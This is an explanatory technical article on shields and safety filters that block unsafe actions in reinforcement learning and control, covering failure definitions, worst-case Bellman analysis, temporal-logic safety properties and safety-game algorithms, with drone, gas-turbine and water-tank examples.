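# Shielding in reinforcement learning and control theory: how monitors override unsafe actions

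## What a shield is and where the idea came from

A shield is a monitor that checks each action a decision-maker chooses before it takes effect, and blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a failure the shield's designers defined in advance. The decision-maker is often a program that learns by trial and error, but it can also be a fixed controller or a piece of hardware. Researchers in machine learning and formal verification (using mathematical proof to check that systems behave as intended) use the word "shield". Control engineers, who developed much the same device using differential equations, usually call it a "safety filter".

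### Learning by trial and error

Most recent work on shields concerns reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from rewards. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a drone that has to deliver a parcel in a city. The program that steers the drone is the agent, and everything it interacts with, including buildings, wind and other aircraft, is the environment. At each moment, the agent observes the environment's state, such as the drone's position on a grid, and picks an action, such as flying one cell north. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward, which might be positive for reaching the destination and slightly negative for every step taken. Over many attempts, the agent learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state.

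The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a table giving the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. In the drone's grid, the probabilities represent the effect of the wind. If the drone flies north from a certain cell, it arrives in the cell above with probability $p$, and with probability $1-p$ a south-west wind pushes it diagonally into a building. The agent aims to maximise the expected return, where the return is $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, determines the weight given to later rewards.

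At the start, the agent knows none of these probabilities. It has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and it can exploit what it has found only gradually. A common method is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one otherwise. This is harmless in a computer game, but some of those random actions will crash a real drone into a wall.

### Why penalties are not enough

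The obvious remedy is to attach a large negative reward to crashing. This has two weaknesses, one during training and one after it.

During training, the agent learns about a penalty by incurring it. García and Fernández (2015) write in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, without some knowledge from outside its own experience, an agent exploring at random must visit an undesirable state before it can label the state undesirable. In their example of a helicopter learning to hover, random exploration can cause repeated crashes. Some mistakes are also irreversible, so the agent may never get to use what it learned.

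After training, an agent can still take unsafe risks because it maximises average return. García and Fernández repeat a 1994 example by Heger in which one policy has an expected return of $311+2\gamma$ and another $310+2\gamma$. The agent picks the first, even though that policy's worst outcome is $44+2\gamma$ and the second yields $310+2\gamma$ every time. It risks getting 266 less in exchange for an average gain of 1. A designer could raise the penalty until the agent prefers the second policy, but that requires a good estimate of how often the bad outcome occurs, and heavy penalties can also impair learning. In a grid-world test in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), an unshielded learner with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the reward that the other learners reached.

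Small experiments show both weaknesses. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a neural network to drive a simulated car around a block, with a penalty and a restart for every crash into a wall. Its rewards rose over time, but it was still crashing when the simulation ended, though some of the late crashes may have come from exploration rather than a bad policy. In drone simulations by Könighofer and colleagues, an agent penalised for collisions learned to take the shortest and narrowest route between buildings in gusty wind, at a fairly high risk of hitting one. In another of their simulations, which added a second drone to avoid, the penalised agent eventually learned not to collide. Penalties can therefore work, but the agent has to collide in order to learn from them, and they don't guarantee that the final policy is safe.

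### Three families of safe reinforcement learning

Könighofer and colleagues sort the remedies into three families. The first, just described, shapes the reward to encourage safe choices. The second adds a cost, separate from the reward, and looks for the policy with the highest return among those that keep the cost below a limit. The third, which includes shields, blocks unsafe actions at run time.

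With a separate cost, the designer doesn't have to convert crashes into units of parcel deliveries. But the limit usually applies to the expected cost, so single runs may exceed it, and an agent that has to estimate the cost from experience has the same problem as the helicopter. Blocking instead stops the unsafe action before it reaches the environment, however badly the agent has learned so far.

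The boundary around the third family is less sharp than it appears in this scheme. Ten years earlier, García and Fernández had divided the field into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores. Their second group included "teacher advice", in which a human or a simple controller helps the learner, and some of that work was already close to shielding. Geramifard and colleagues, for instance, assumed a function that checks whether an action in a given state would end in catastrophe. If it would, the teacher's action replaced the learner's. Alshiekh and colleagues themselves describe a shield as a teacher that provides safe actions only if absolutely necessary and doesn't need to alter the reward. They go further by computing the teacher's knowledge from a written specification, with a proof that the result is correct.

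### What a shield needs

A shield adds a step to the loop between agent and environment. The environment reports its state to both the agent and the shield, and the agent proposes an action. The shield checks whether the action is safe in that state, then either passes it on unchanged or replaces it with a safe one. The environment carries out the action it receives and returns a reward, and the cycle repeats. In a variant called pre-shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before the agent chooses. When there are only a few possible actions, a shield may mask the unsafe ones. When actions are continuous quantities, such as a steering angle, it may change the proposed action to a nearby safe value. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts both methods as shielding. With either method, the learning algorithm can stay unchanged, and the shield remains active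 after training.

A shield first needs a definition of failure. For the drone, this can be as simple as entering a cell that contains a building. The definition is separate from the reward and doesn't depend on how fast the parcel arrives.

A shield also needs a model of what can follow from each action. The outside knowledge that García and Fernández call for enters through this model. The model can be much simpler than the world because it only has to include features that affect safety; the drone's shield can ignore the temperature and even the parcel's destination. But every guarantee holds only relative to the model. As Könighofer and colleagues note, a shield can ensure that the system never reaches a state marked "collision", but not that a vision system has classified an object correctly, and it offers no protection from a hazard that the model leaves out. Alshiekh and colleagues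 call the need for a model the main downside of their method, but they argue that it is unavoidable because, if the permissible actions depend on the state, something has to specify which actions are permissible in each state.

The third requirement is a way to compute which actions are safe, which takes more than checking whether the next state is a failure. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) says the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action can break no rule now and still steer the system into a state from which disaster is unavoidable. The drone's grid contains such a state, an empty cell beside a building where a gust can carry the drone into the wall whether it heads north or east. A shield that treats the wind as an opponent has to keep the drone out of that cell as well as out of the building. The safe set is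 all the states from which the agent can avoid failure forever, and an action is safe if it is certain to keep the system inside that set.

Finally, the shield needs an action to replace the one it blocks. Inside the safe set, at least one safe action exists by definition. A real system may end up outside that set because the model was wrong, so the designer must prepare a fallback in advance, such as braking, landing or taking the least dangerous action available. If no safe action exists even at the start, no shield can exist, and Könighofer and colleagues say the practical solution is to lower the safety requirement, if possible.

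### From factory supervisors to shielded learning

The idea of a component that can only forbid actions predates its use in machine learning. Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987) studies systems that change through separate events rather than continuously. Their later survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), gives the example of a machine that is idle, working or down, with events such as starting a job, finishing it and breaking down. The theory calls an event controllable if an outside agent can prevent it, such as starting a job, and uncontrollable if the agent cannot, such as breaking down. A supervisor watches the sequence of events and disables some controllable ones to keep the system within a specification.

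A supervisor could often satisfy the specification by forbidding everything, so Ramadge and Wonham looked for the one that forbids as little as possible. They showed that, when the supervisor sees every event, any specification contains a unique largest set of behaviours that the supervisor can enforce, and that an algorithm can find this set. Shield designers later adopted the same standard and called it minimum interference.

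Supervisory control theory met a cool reception. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) recall in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* that computer scientists found the mathematics trivial, while an anonymous reviewer from the control side wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering". The third journal to consider the original paper accepted it. The size of the models was a more lasting obstacle. Ten machines with five states each give a combined model of about ten million states, and shields have the same problem.

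The word "shield" came from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues considered circuits that are too complex to verify fully or that come from suppliers who keep the design secret. Earlier techniques for enforcing rules on running software could halt the program or delay its actions until they were shown to be harmless. But a circuit has to produce an output at every clock tick, so Bloem and colleagues proposed adding a small component, the shield, that corrects a wrong output within the same tick and only when necessary.

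Their main example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. Three rules must hold: the two roads never have green together; both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches; and green never passes from one road to the other without a moment of red for both. Write $h$ and $f$ for the controller's signals to the highway and the farm road (1 for green, 0 for red), and $p=1$ for an approaching emergency vehicle. The first two rules then need only this correction:

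$$h' = \neg p \wedge h, \qquad f' = \neg p \wedge \neg h \wedge f.$$

The shield leaves the highway light green unless an emergency vehicle is coming, and leaves the farm road light green unless an emergency vehicle is coming or the highway has green. This shield consists of three logic gates, however complex the controller is. The third rule requires memory, because whether an output is allowed depends on the previous one. Bloem and colleagues deliberately added a rare bug that made a controller switch directly from green on the farm road to green on the highway. The shield showed red to both roads for one step, then went back to copying the controller.

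Computing such shields was quick for small sets of rules but slow for larger ones. For a circuit that manages access to a shared data bus, the computation was still unfinished after an hour for three of nine combinations of rules. Bloem and colleagues did not expect this to matter much in practice, since a system tends to have few critical properties.

The idea needed two changes to work for a learning agent. The hardware shield was designed for rare violations. It was meant to hand back control within a fixed number of steps, and if a second error occurred before then, it kept enforcing the rules but no longer kept its output close to the original. An exploring agent makes errors constantly. The traffic-light rules also concern the controller's own signals, whereas a drone's safety depends on where its actions take it. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore computed the shield from a safety specification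 and a simplified model of the environment, and proved that, given that model, it blocks only actions it cannot safely allow.

It is slightly unclear which work came first. Könighofer and colleagues credit *Shield synthesis* (2017), a journal article that grew out of the hardware work, with introducing shields for reinforcement learning, but they also date the first works on shielded reinforcement learning to 2018. Alshiekh and colleagues' paper was circulating by August 2017. Fulton and Platzer independently developed a related scheme, published in 2018, that uses a theorem prover to justify which actions a learner may take.

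### Invariant sets and safety filters

Control theory approached the same problem for systems that move through continuous space. In 1942 the mathematician Mitio Nagumo published, in German, a condition under which a system described by a differential equation never leaves a given region, which is then called invariant. For a region with a smooth boundary, it is enough to check the boundary. If the system's velocity is directed inward or along the boundary at every point on it, a system that starts inside the region stays there. Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated the paper into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* because so much current work on safe control builds on it.

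*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) lists rediscoveries of the theorem by Bony and by Brezis around 1970, and apparently another in the 2000s by researchers who wanted to verify systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. Viability theory extended the question to systems that someone can steer, which is the step that matters most for shields. A region is controlled invariant if, from every point in it, some choice of control keeps the system inside. The largest such region that contains no failure is the continuous form of the safe set.

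Ames and colleagues think that control theory nonetheless paid much less attention to safety than to stability (whether a system settles where it should) until autonomous machines arrived. A safety filter takes a command from any controller, uses the invariant set to test whether the command could lead to a violation later, and alters it if so. The Simplex architecture, an older related method, switches from a complex controller to a simple, trusted one when the complex one endangers the system.

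The two traditions developed largely separately for a long time, but recent work draws on both. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) computes a controlled invariant set, a concept from control theory, and uses it as a shield around an arbitrary reinforcement learner. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) treats a method called "model predictive shielding" as one of several safety filters.

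Applications have followed more slowly. Könighofer and colleagues report that shielded learning began with computer games and has only recently taken its first steps in robotics and autonomous driving. The software, however, has become easy to use. With the tools in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a programmer can add a shield to an ordinary training script in three steps. The tools get the model from the code of the simulated grid world, so the user does not need to write it or look at it. A drone flying over a real city has no such code, so someone still has to build its model.

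## Defining failure: error states, fatal transitions and forbidden sequences

Before anyone can compute which actions are safe, a designer has to state what must never happen. This is easy for the delivery drone but harder for other machines. A gas turbine is damaged only by heavy humming. A valve wears out if it switches too often, although neither "open" nor "closed" is a fault in itself. Researchers have defined failure as a state, a single step or a sequence of steps. The choice affects what a learner must experience before it can avoid failure and what a shield can guarantee.

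### Error states

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, start from a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure passes some threshold. The plant's return is its yield, and they consider it inappropriate to make the same number reflect the cost of an explosion, for instance when lives are at stake. They therefore mark a set $\Phi$ of error states, independently of the reward. Entering one ends the run. The risk of a policy $\pi$ from a state $x$ is the probability that the run reaches an error state:

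$$\rho^{\pi}(x) = P(\exists i:\ x_i \in \Phi \mid x_0 = x).$$

Defining risk by error states differs from the common idea of risk as variability. In one grid world, a policy that reached the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance of return than one that reached the goal as fast as possible.

A learner can estimate the risk of failure, $\rho$, with the usual methods if it receives a second signal, which is 1 when a run ends in an error state and 0 at every other step. The signal adds up to 1 or 0 over a run, so its average across runs is the probability of failure. The designer sets a limit $\omega$ on that probability, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest value $V$ within the limit by maximising $\xi V - \rho$. It starts with $\xi=0$, so that only risk counts, and raises $\xi$ step by step until the risk passes $\omega$. A fixed penalty for failure does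 not let the designer set this limit directly.

Geibel and Wysotzki tried this on a simulated tank that feeds a distillation column. Liquid enters at a random rate, and the controller chooses the outflow at each of 16 steps. The outflow should stay near 0.8, and a tank level below 0.25 or above 0.75 is an error state. Li and colleagues had earlier solved the same problem by numerical optimisation, which required linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows. The figures below are the summed squared deviations from the desired outflow, so lower is better.

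| Method | Failure allowed in 20% of runs | Failure allowed in 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation by Li and colleagues | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned controller that reads the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |
| Learned fixed schedule of outflows | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

The controller that reads the level performs clearly better than either schedule, but it also has more information, since Li and colleagues' method produces a fixed schedule. Of the two schedules, the learned one was better at the looser limit and worse at the tighter one.

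The learner estimated risk from its own failures. Failing is harmless in a simulation, but in a real plant it means flooding the tank. García and Fernández tested the method on a simulated helicopter that had to hover in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012), which preceded their survey. Learning the risk function took about 3,000 episodes, and crashes became considerably rarer only after that. In a business simulation with 100 episodes, the learner went bankrupt too seldom to learn the risk at all. Geibel and Wysotzki acknowledge that their method gives no guarantee in advance, only an estimate of the risk once the policy exists.

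### Fatal transitions

*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) aims to let a learner explore on an industrial plant without ever damaging it. It defines failure by single transitions. A transition is fatal if its reward is below a threshold $\tau$, and the paper's other definitions follow from this one. In the table, "can" means with probability above zero.

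| | State | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | (no such state) | can cause a fatal transition |
| Supercritical | no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition never follows | can lead to a supercritical state |
| Critical | not supercritical, but at least one action is fatal or supercritical | neither fatal nor supercritical, but can lead to a critical state |
| Safe | neither critical nor supercritical | neither fatal, supercritical nor critical |

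In the drone's grid, the empty cell where a gust can always cause a crash is supercritical. A neighbouring cell is critical if one move leads into the supercritical cell and another leads away from it. Flying into that neighbouring cell is then a critical action, although the drone can still escape.

Shield designers include both safe and critical states in the safe set, because the agent can avoid failure forever from either. Hans and colleagues define a safe policy more strictly, as one that takes only safe actions in safe states and returns from any critical state to a safe one after finitely many non-fatal steps. Such a policy keeps a margin that a shield with minimum interference would let the agent use up.

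Counting any probability above zero makes the classification very strict. In Geibel and Wysotzki's grid world, a move goes in an unintended direction 21% of the time, so from any square where the agent still has to move, a series of such moves can end in an error state. If entering an error state counted as fatal, all those squares would be supercritical and no safe policy would exist. Yet the policy with the lowest risk kept the probability of failure below 13% from each of them. With this kind of randomness, a designer has to accept some probability of failure, and a later section covers shields that allow for this.

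To find out how bad things can get after an action, Hans and colleagues alter the Bellman equation, the standard formula for the value of an action. The standard version adds the expected reward of the next step to the discounted value of what follows. Theirs keeps only the lowest reward still to come:

$$Q^*_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'} \min\Big[ R^a_{s,s'},\ \max_{a'} Q^*_{\min}(s',a') \Big].$$

The outer minimum picks the worst state $s'$ the action can lead to. For that state, the formula takes the lower of the immediate reward $R^a_{s,s'}$ and the lowest later reward the agent will see if it acts as well as possible from then on. A state is supercritical if even its best action has a value below $\tau$. Any constant below the lowest possible reward also satisfies the equation but is useless, so Hans and colleagues specify a "non-trivial" solution.

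A backup policy, learned with the equation, takes over when exploration leads to an unfamiliar state, then returns the system to a familiar one. A safety function estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the agent tried an action and then handed control to the backup policy.

### A gas turbine with no way out

Hans and colleagues tested the method on BurnSim, a small simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming damages it. The state consists of the fuel $f$ and the humming $h$. At each step the agent can cut the fuel by 0.05, keep it or raise it by 0.05, within the range from 0 to just under 1. The humming and the reward then follow from the new fuel level:

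$$h_{t+1} = \max\left(2 f_{t+1} h_t,\ \frac{f_{t+1}}{5}\right), \qquad r_t = 4 f_{t+1}^2 - \left(\frac{h_{t+1} - f_{t+1}/5}{5}\right)^2.$$

A reward below $\tau=-1$ is fatal.

Take a turbine at fuel 0.9 and humming 5. The reward for being there is $4(0.81) - (4.82/5)^2 \approx 2.31$, which looks healthy. Suppose the agent now does the cautious thing and cuts the fuel to 0.85. The humming still rises, to $2(0.85)(5) = 8.5$, and the reward falls to $2.89 - 2.78 \approx 0.11$. After a second cut, to 0.80, the humming is 13.6 and the reward is $2.56 - 7.23 \approx -4.67$. The other first moves end even worse:

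| First action | Fuel and humming after it | Reward | Best reward possible at the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | 0.85 and 8.5 | 0.11 | −4.67 |
| Keep | 0.90 and 9.0 | 0.13 | −6.27 |
| Raise | 0.95 and 9.5 | 0.14 | −8.21 |

All nine two-action sequences are fatal, so the state is supercritical. Ranking the first actions by immediate reward also puts them in exactly the wrong order, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would raise the fuel.

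The cause is the factor $2f$. Humming grows whenever the fuel is above 0.5, and a turbine at 0.9 needs eight cuts to get down to 0.5, during which the humming grows almost tenfold. According to the equations, a turbine at fuel 0.9 can no longer avoid failure if its humming is above about 0.73, but the reward becomes fatal only when the humming reaches about 10.5. A monitor that checked only for fatal rewards would miss nearly the whole dangerous region.

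A good policy can't always stay far away from this region. The reward is never above 1 at fuel 0.5 or less, but the best possible average is 1.166. To reach that average, a policy has to spend part of its time where the humming grows and cut back before it is too late.

Hans and colleagues ran two experiments, each starting from a safe state and widening the explored area level by level. In the first, they gave the agent a backup policy that raised the fuel if it was at most 0.4 and otherwise cut it. In the second, the agent learned its backup policy from 324 transitions recorded from a teacher. Neither experiment caused a fatal transition, and both covered large parts of the area that the agent could safely explore. The second covered less because its weaker backup policy made some harmless actions look unsafe. Using the collected data, neural fitted Q-iteration found policies with an average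 reward of 1.166 in both experiments, equal to the optimum. Dynamic programming reached 1.164 in the first and 1.132 in the second.

These results are good, but BurnSim is an easy problem, with two state variables and no randomness. The safety function was estimated from data, and Hans and colleagues list as open questions how large its error is and how to handle systems that are random or have many variables. They had not yet tried the method on a real plant.

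Tying failure to reward also lets the turbine hum more heavily when it produces more power, although nothing suggests that power makes humming less damaging. Solving $r_t=-1$ for the humming gives a limit of $5\sqrt{1+4f^2}+f/5$, which is about 7.2 at fuel 0.5 and 10.5 at fuel 0.9. García and Fernández object to this link between risk and reward. A separate damage signal with its own threshold would avoid the problem without changing the rest of the classification.

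### Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous

If a learner can neither afford failures nor estimate the worst reward to come, it needs some other warning sign. García and Fernández use unfamiliarity. Their agent keeps a memory of states together with the actions it took there. A state $s$ is known if it lies within a distance $\theta$ of some state $s_j$ in memory, and unknown otherwise, and the risk function is simply

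$$\varrho(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min_j d(s,s_j) < \theta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

"Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning" (García and Fernández, 2012) borrows Geibel and Wysotzki's error states and assumes that all of them lie in the unknown region. The agent first copies a safe but mediocre controller, then adds small random changes to the copied actions in search of better ones. Whenever it reaches an unknown state, the original controller takes over until the agent is back in a known one.

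Even an agent that only copies recorded actions can need the controller to take over. García and Fernández first recorded 100 helicopter flights, 600,000 cases in all, and had the agent repeat the recorded action from the most similar state. The helicopter kept crashing because small mismatches added up until it reached states unlike any in the recordings, where the nearest recorded action was a poor choice. When the controller took over in those states, the agent learned to hover without crashing.

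For the helicopter, an error state meant flying faster than 5 metres per second along any axis, drifting more than 20 metres off position, spinning faster than two turns per second, or tilting more than 30 degrees from the target orientation. With small or moderate random changes, the agent never crashed but didn't improve much. With larger changes, it crashed a few times, but its total reward over 5,000 episodes was $-7.57\times10^7$, compared with $-18.01\times10^7$ for moderate changes. The program that had won a 2009 competition on this task scored slightly better, at $-7.13\times10^7$, but crashed significantly more often.

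A known state can still be dangerous, however, because "known" means only that the agent has been somewhere similar. The assumption that no error state lies nearby depends on the original controller and on $\theta$. García and Fernández set $\theta$ to the average distance between successive states in a run of that controller, and they warn that a bad value can make a dangerous state count as known. When they filled the memory from a policy that crashed in nearly every flight, the agent crashed more often and ended up flying worse. They describe the method as completely safe only while the agent sticks to copying.

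### Forbidden sequences

Some rules apply to a sequence of steps rather than to a state or a single step. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the inflow valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres enter per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in its new position for at least three seconds after every switch. Opening a closed valve is therefore usually allowed, but not if it closed a second ago.

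They write such rules in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. $G$ means "at every step from now on" and $X$ means "at the next step". The rule for closing the valve is

$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big).$$

Whenever the valve closes, it must stay closed for at least three consecutive steps.

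This is a safety property in a precise sense. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property $P$ as a set of infinite sequences of states, namely those that satisfy it. It is a safety property if every sequence $\sigma$ outside the set goes wrong at some identifiable point, after which no continuation $\beta$ can repair it:

$$\sigma \notin P \ \Rightarrow\ \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P,$$

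where $\sigma_i$ stands for the first $i$ states of $\sigma$. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, call such a beginning a bad prefix. For the valve, "open, closed, open" is a bad prefix.

A small automaton can detect bad prefixes. It reads the valve's position once a second and stores only as much of the past as the rule needs. Here it needs six states, which record the current position and whether the valve last switched one, two, or at least three seconds ago. Any switch that comes too early sends the automaton to a seventh state, the error state, which it never leaves. The designer then treats the tank and the automaton as one combined system, with states such as "50 litres, valve closed for one second". In this system, the rule about sequences becomes a rule about states again, because it only requires that the automaton never enter the error state.

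Kupferman and Vardi show that this conversion works for every safety property in linear temporal logic, but an automaton that recognises every bad prefix may need a number of states doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For most rules that people would naturally write, it is enough to catch at least one bad prefix of every violation, and an automaton that does this is no larger than the ones verification tools already build. After the conversion, shield designers can work with states alone. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), for example, defines a safety property as a set of states.

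The valve rule is meant only to protect the valve, but it also changes which water levels are safe. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, since three seconds at 2 litres per second could add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres while the valve is closed. If the valve could switch every second, the limits would be 97 and 2 litres by the same reasoning, so the rule narrows the agent's working range by 6 litres.

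### Safety and liveness

Other requirements state that something good must eventually happen, such as that the drone delivers its parcel. Alpern and Schneider call these liveness properties, and their definition is nearly the reverse of the one for safety. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning $\alpha$ has some continuation that satisfies it:

$$\forall \alpha\ \exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in P.$$

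The drone could still deliver the parcel later, however long it has been circling. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "deliver the parcel without hitting anything on the way" combines never hitting anything before the delivery with eventually making the delivery.

An ordinary shield cannot enforce the liveness half, because it works by preventing bad prefixes and a liveness property has none. A drone that never takes off satisfies the safety half. Adding a deadline sometimes solves the problem. "Deliver within ten minutes" is a safety property because ten minutes without a delivery is a bad prefix, but the automaton needs more states to count the time.

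When a goal has no deadline, a shield can at least keep it achievable. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, block any action after which the agent could no longer be sure of reaching its goals, such as a move into a loop that it cannot leave. Liveness then stays achievable at every step, but they point out that the shield does not enforce it, so the agent may still put off reaching its goals forever.

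*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that enforces progress. The shield needs a graph of the possible moves but not their probabilities. It uses the graph to compute in advance which moves count as progress, and during the run it uses the history so far to check whether the agent is making any. It then shifts the policy's action probabilities towards those moves, by an amount the operator can change at any time. A robot with a nearly empty battery might need a strong push towards the charging station, and one with a full battery only a slight one. Anand and colleagues proved that the loss in expected reward can be arbitrarily small if all states in the safe region are reachable from one another. They tested the shield on a simulated factory robot on a small grid.

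A safety shield has to step in just before the system would leave the safe set, and can stay passive until then. A liveness shield has no such deadline, because one more step of delay never makes success impossible by itself. The operator therefore decides how soon and how strongly the shield intervenes.

### Who decides what counts as failure

In all of this work, people write the definition of failure. Georgescu and colleagues assume that a system engineer or an expert in the field supplies it. The definition can rarely be derived from the reward. In 2021, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues wrote 42 properties describing safe behaviour in 31 Atari games and found that the best available agents violated most of the properties.

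Minimum interference compounds the harm of leaving out an error state, because the shield must let the agent enter any dangerous state missing from the list. The shield's own statistics won't reveal the omission. Geibel and Wysotzki's tank shows how much an omission can change the measured failure rate. In the version described above, only the tank level could cause a failure, and the most cautious learned controllers met the limits in all test runs. An engineer who forgot to limit the concentrations of the two substances in the tank would therefore have reported a failure rate of about zero. In a fuller version that included those limits, the lowest risk the learner reached was 6.2%, though Geibel and Wysotzki expect that more information about the inflows would reduce it.

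Trying to list every imaginable failure also causes problems. Each extra rule shrinks the safe set, as the valve rule did, and rules can contradict each other. In Georgescu and colleagues' mine pump example, the pump must run when the water is high to prevent flooding, but must be off when methane is present to avoid the risk of an explosion. The two rules are compatible only because the specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the shield's behaviour is undefined.

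The system can repair such a specification while it runs. It detects that an assumption has failed, pauses the agent and weakens the assumption to fit what happened. If the rules are then impossible to satisfy, it also weakens a rule, changing as little as it can. For the mine, that means giving up part of the protection against either flooding or explosion, and the smallest change to a formula may not do the least harm. The system explains in readable form what it weakened and why, but it makes the repair without anyone's approval. An engineer who cares which protection is weakened first has to specify that preference in advance.

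## Working backwards from failure to find which actions are safe

Once an engineer has listed the error states, an algorithm can work out which other states the agent has to avoid and which actions the shield has to block. The algorithm needs a model with a finite number of states, but it doesn't need probabilities because it assumes the worst possible outcome of every action.

### A game against the environment

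In what computer scientists call a safety game, an opponent controls everything the agent doesn't, and the agent wins if it never reaches an error state. In the drone's grid, the agent picks a direction, and the opponent sees that choice before deciding whether the wind blows. Könighofer and colleagues turn an MDP into a safety game by deleting the probabilities and letting the opponent choose among the possible outcomes.

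To solve the game, the algorithm builds up a set $D$ of lost states. It starts with the error states $E$. In each round it adds every state in which the opponent can answer any action by moving into the set:

$$D_0 = E, \qquad D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{\, s : \text{every action in } s \text{ has an outcome in } D_i \,\}.$$

The algorithm stops when a round adds no states to $E$. The states it has added are the supercritical ones, which papers on shields call dangerous. All remaining states form the safe set $W$, and the shield allows an action if all its outcomes lie in $W$. Hans and colleagues' formula for the lowest future reward also considers the best action against the worst outcome, but it produces a number instead of the game's yes-or-no answer.

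In the drone's grid, the first round adds the supercritical cell beside the building. The second round adds cells from which the wind can force a crash in two moves, and the third adds cells from which it can force one in three.

A simple program would check every state again in each round. A faster one stores, for each state, how many actions still have no outcome in $D$. When a state joins $D$, the program looks up the transitions that lead into it and crosses off the actions they belong to. A state with no actions left also joins $D$. The program handles each transition only once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the model, or $O(n+m)$ for $n$ states and $m$ transitions. *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020) gives this bound for safety games. The model can still be very large, a problem discussed in a later section.

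Every state in the safe set $W$ has at least one action whose outcomes all lie in $W$, because otherwise the algorithm would have added that state to $D$ before stopping. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) calls such a set closed. The agent can stay inside it forever, and the shield only has to look one step ahead while the system runs. For example, a car approaching a cliff brakes early because $W$ already excludes the states in which braking comes too late.

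No set larger than $W$ would work, because no strategy guarantees that the agent will avoid an error from a state outside $W$. *Games on Graphs* (2024) sets out the standard proof that, from every position, exactly one of the two players can force a win. In the proof, each lost state is numbered by the round in which it joined $D$. From a state numbered $i$, the opponent can always answer the agent's action with an outcome that has a lower number, so the play reaches an error state after at most $i$ moves.

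### From rules and a model to a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues build the game from two automata. The specification automaton from the previous section detects broken rules. The abstraction is a coarse model of how the environment can respond. It reads the same observations and actions, and enters its own error state when something happens that the designer considered impossible.

An abstraction must include every response the real environment can give, though it may also include responses that never occur. It can have finitely many states even if the real environment has infinitely many.

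A position in the game is a pair consisting of a state of the specification automaton and a state of the abstraction. The two automata move together, step by step. Write $Q$ and $Q_M$ for their sets of states, and $F$ and $F_M$ for the states that are not errors. The agent has not lost as long as the position is in

$$F^g = (F \times Q_M) \cup \big(Q \times (Q_M \setminus F_M)\big).$$

The first part contains the positions where the agent has broken no rule. The second contains those where the environment has done something the abstraction excludes, which counts as a win for the agent. The backward algorithm starts from the remaining positions, where the agent has broken a rule although the environment behaved as the abstraction allows, and computes the safe set $W$.

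The shield is then little more than a table. It keeps track of the current position $g$ and allows the actions

$$A(g) = \{\, a : \delta(g,l,a) \in W \text{ for every possible next observation } l \,\},$$

where $\delta$ gives the next position. A pre-shield passes this list to the agent, and a post-shield checks the agent's choice against it. The agent can also submit several actions in order of preference, in which case the shield takes the first safe one. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) points out that pre-shields and post-shields come from the same solution of the game, so the computation is identical.

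That solution is maximally permissive, meaning it contains every safe action in every safe state. An ordinary safe controller needs only one safe action per state. For Georgescu and colleagues' mine pump, a simple controller would pump only when the water is high. The permissive shield also lets the agent pump at other times if there is no methane, which is useful if the price of electricity varies.

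### The water tank in full

In the 100-litre hot-water tank from the previous section, an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and every valve setting has to last at least three seconds. The tank also has a heater, whose energy use depends on the water level in a way nobody knows in advance. The agent has to learn to save energy, but the shield can ignore the heater.

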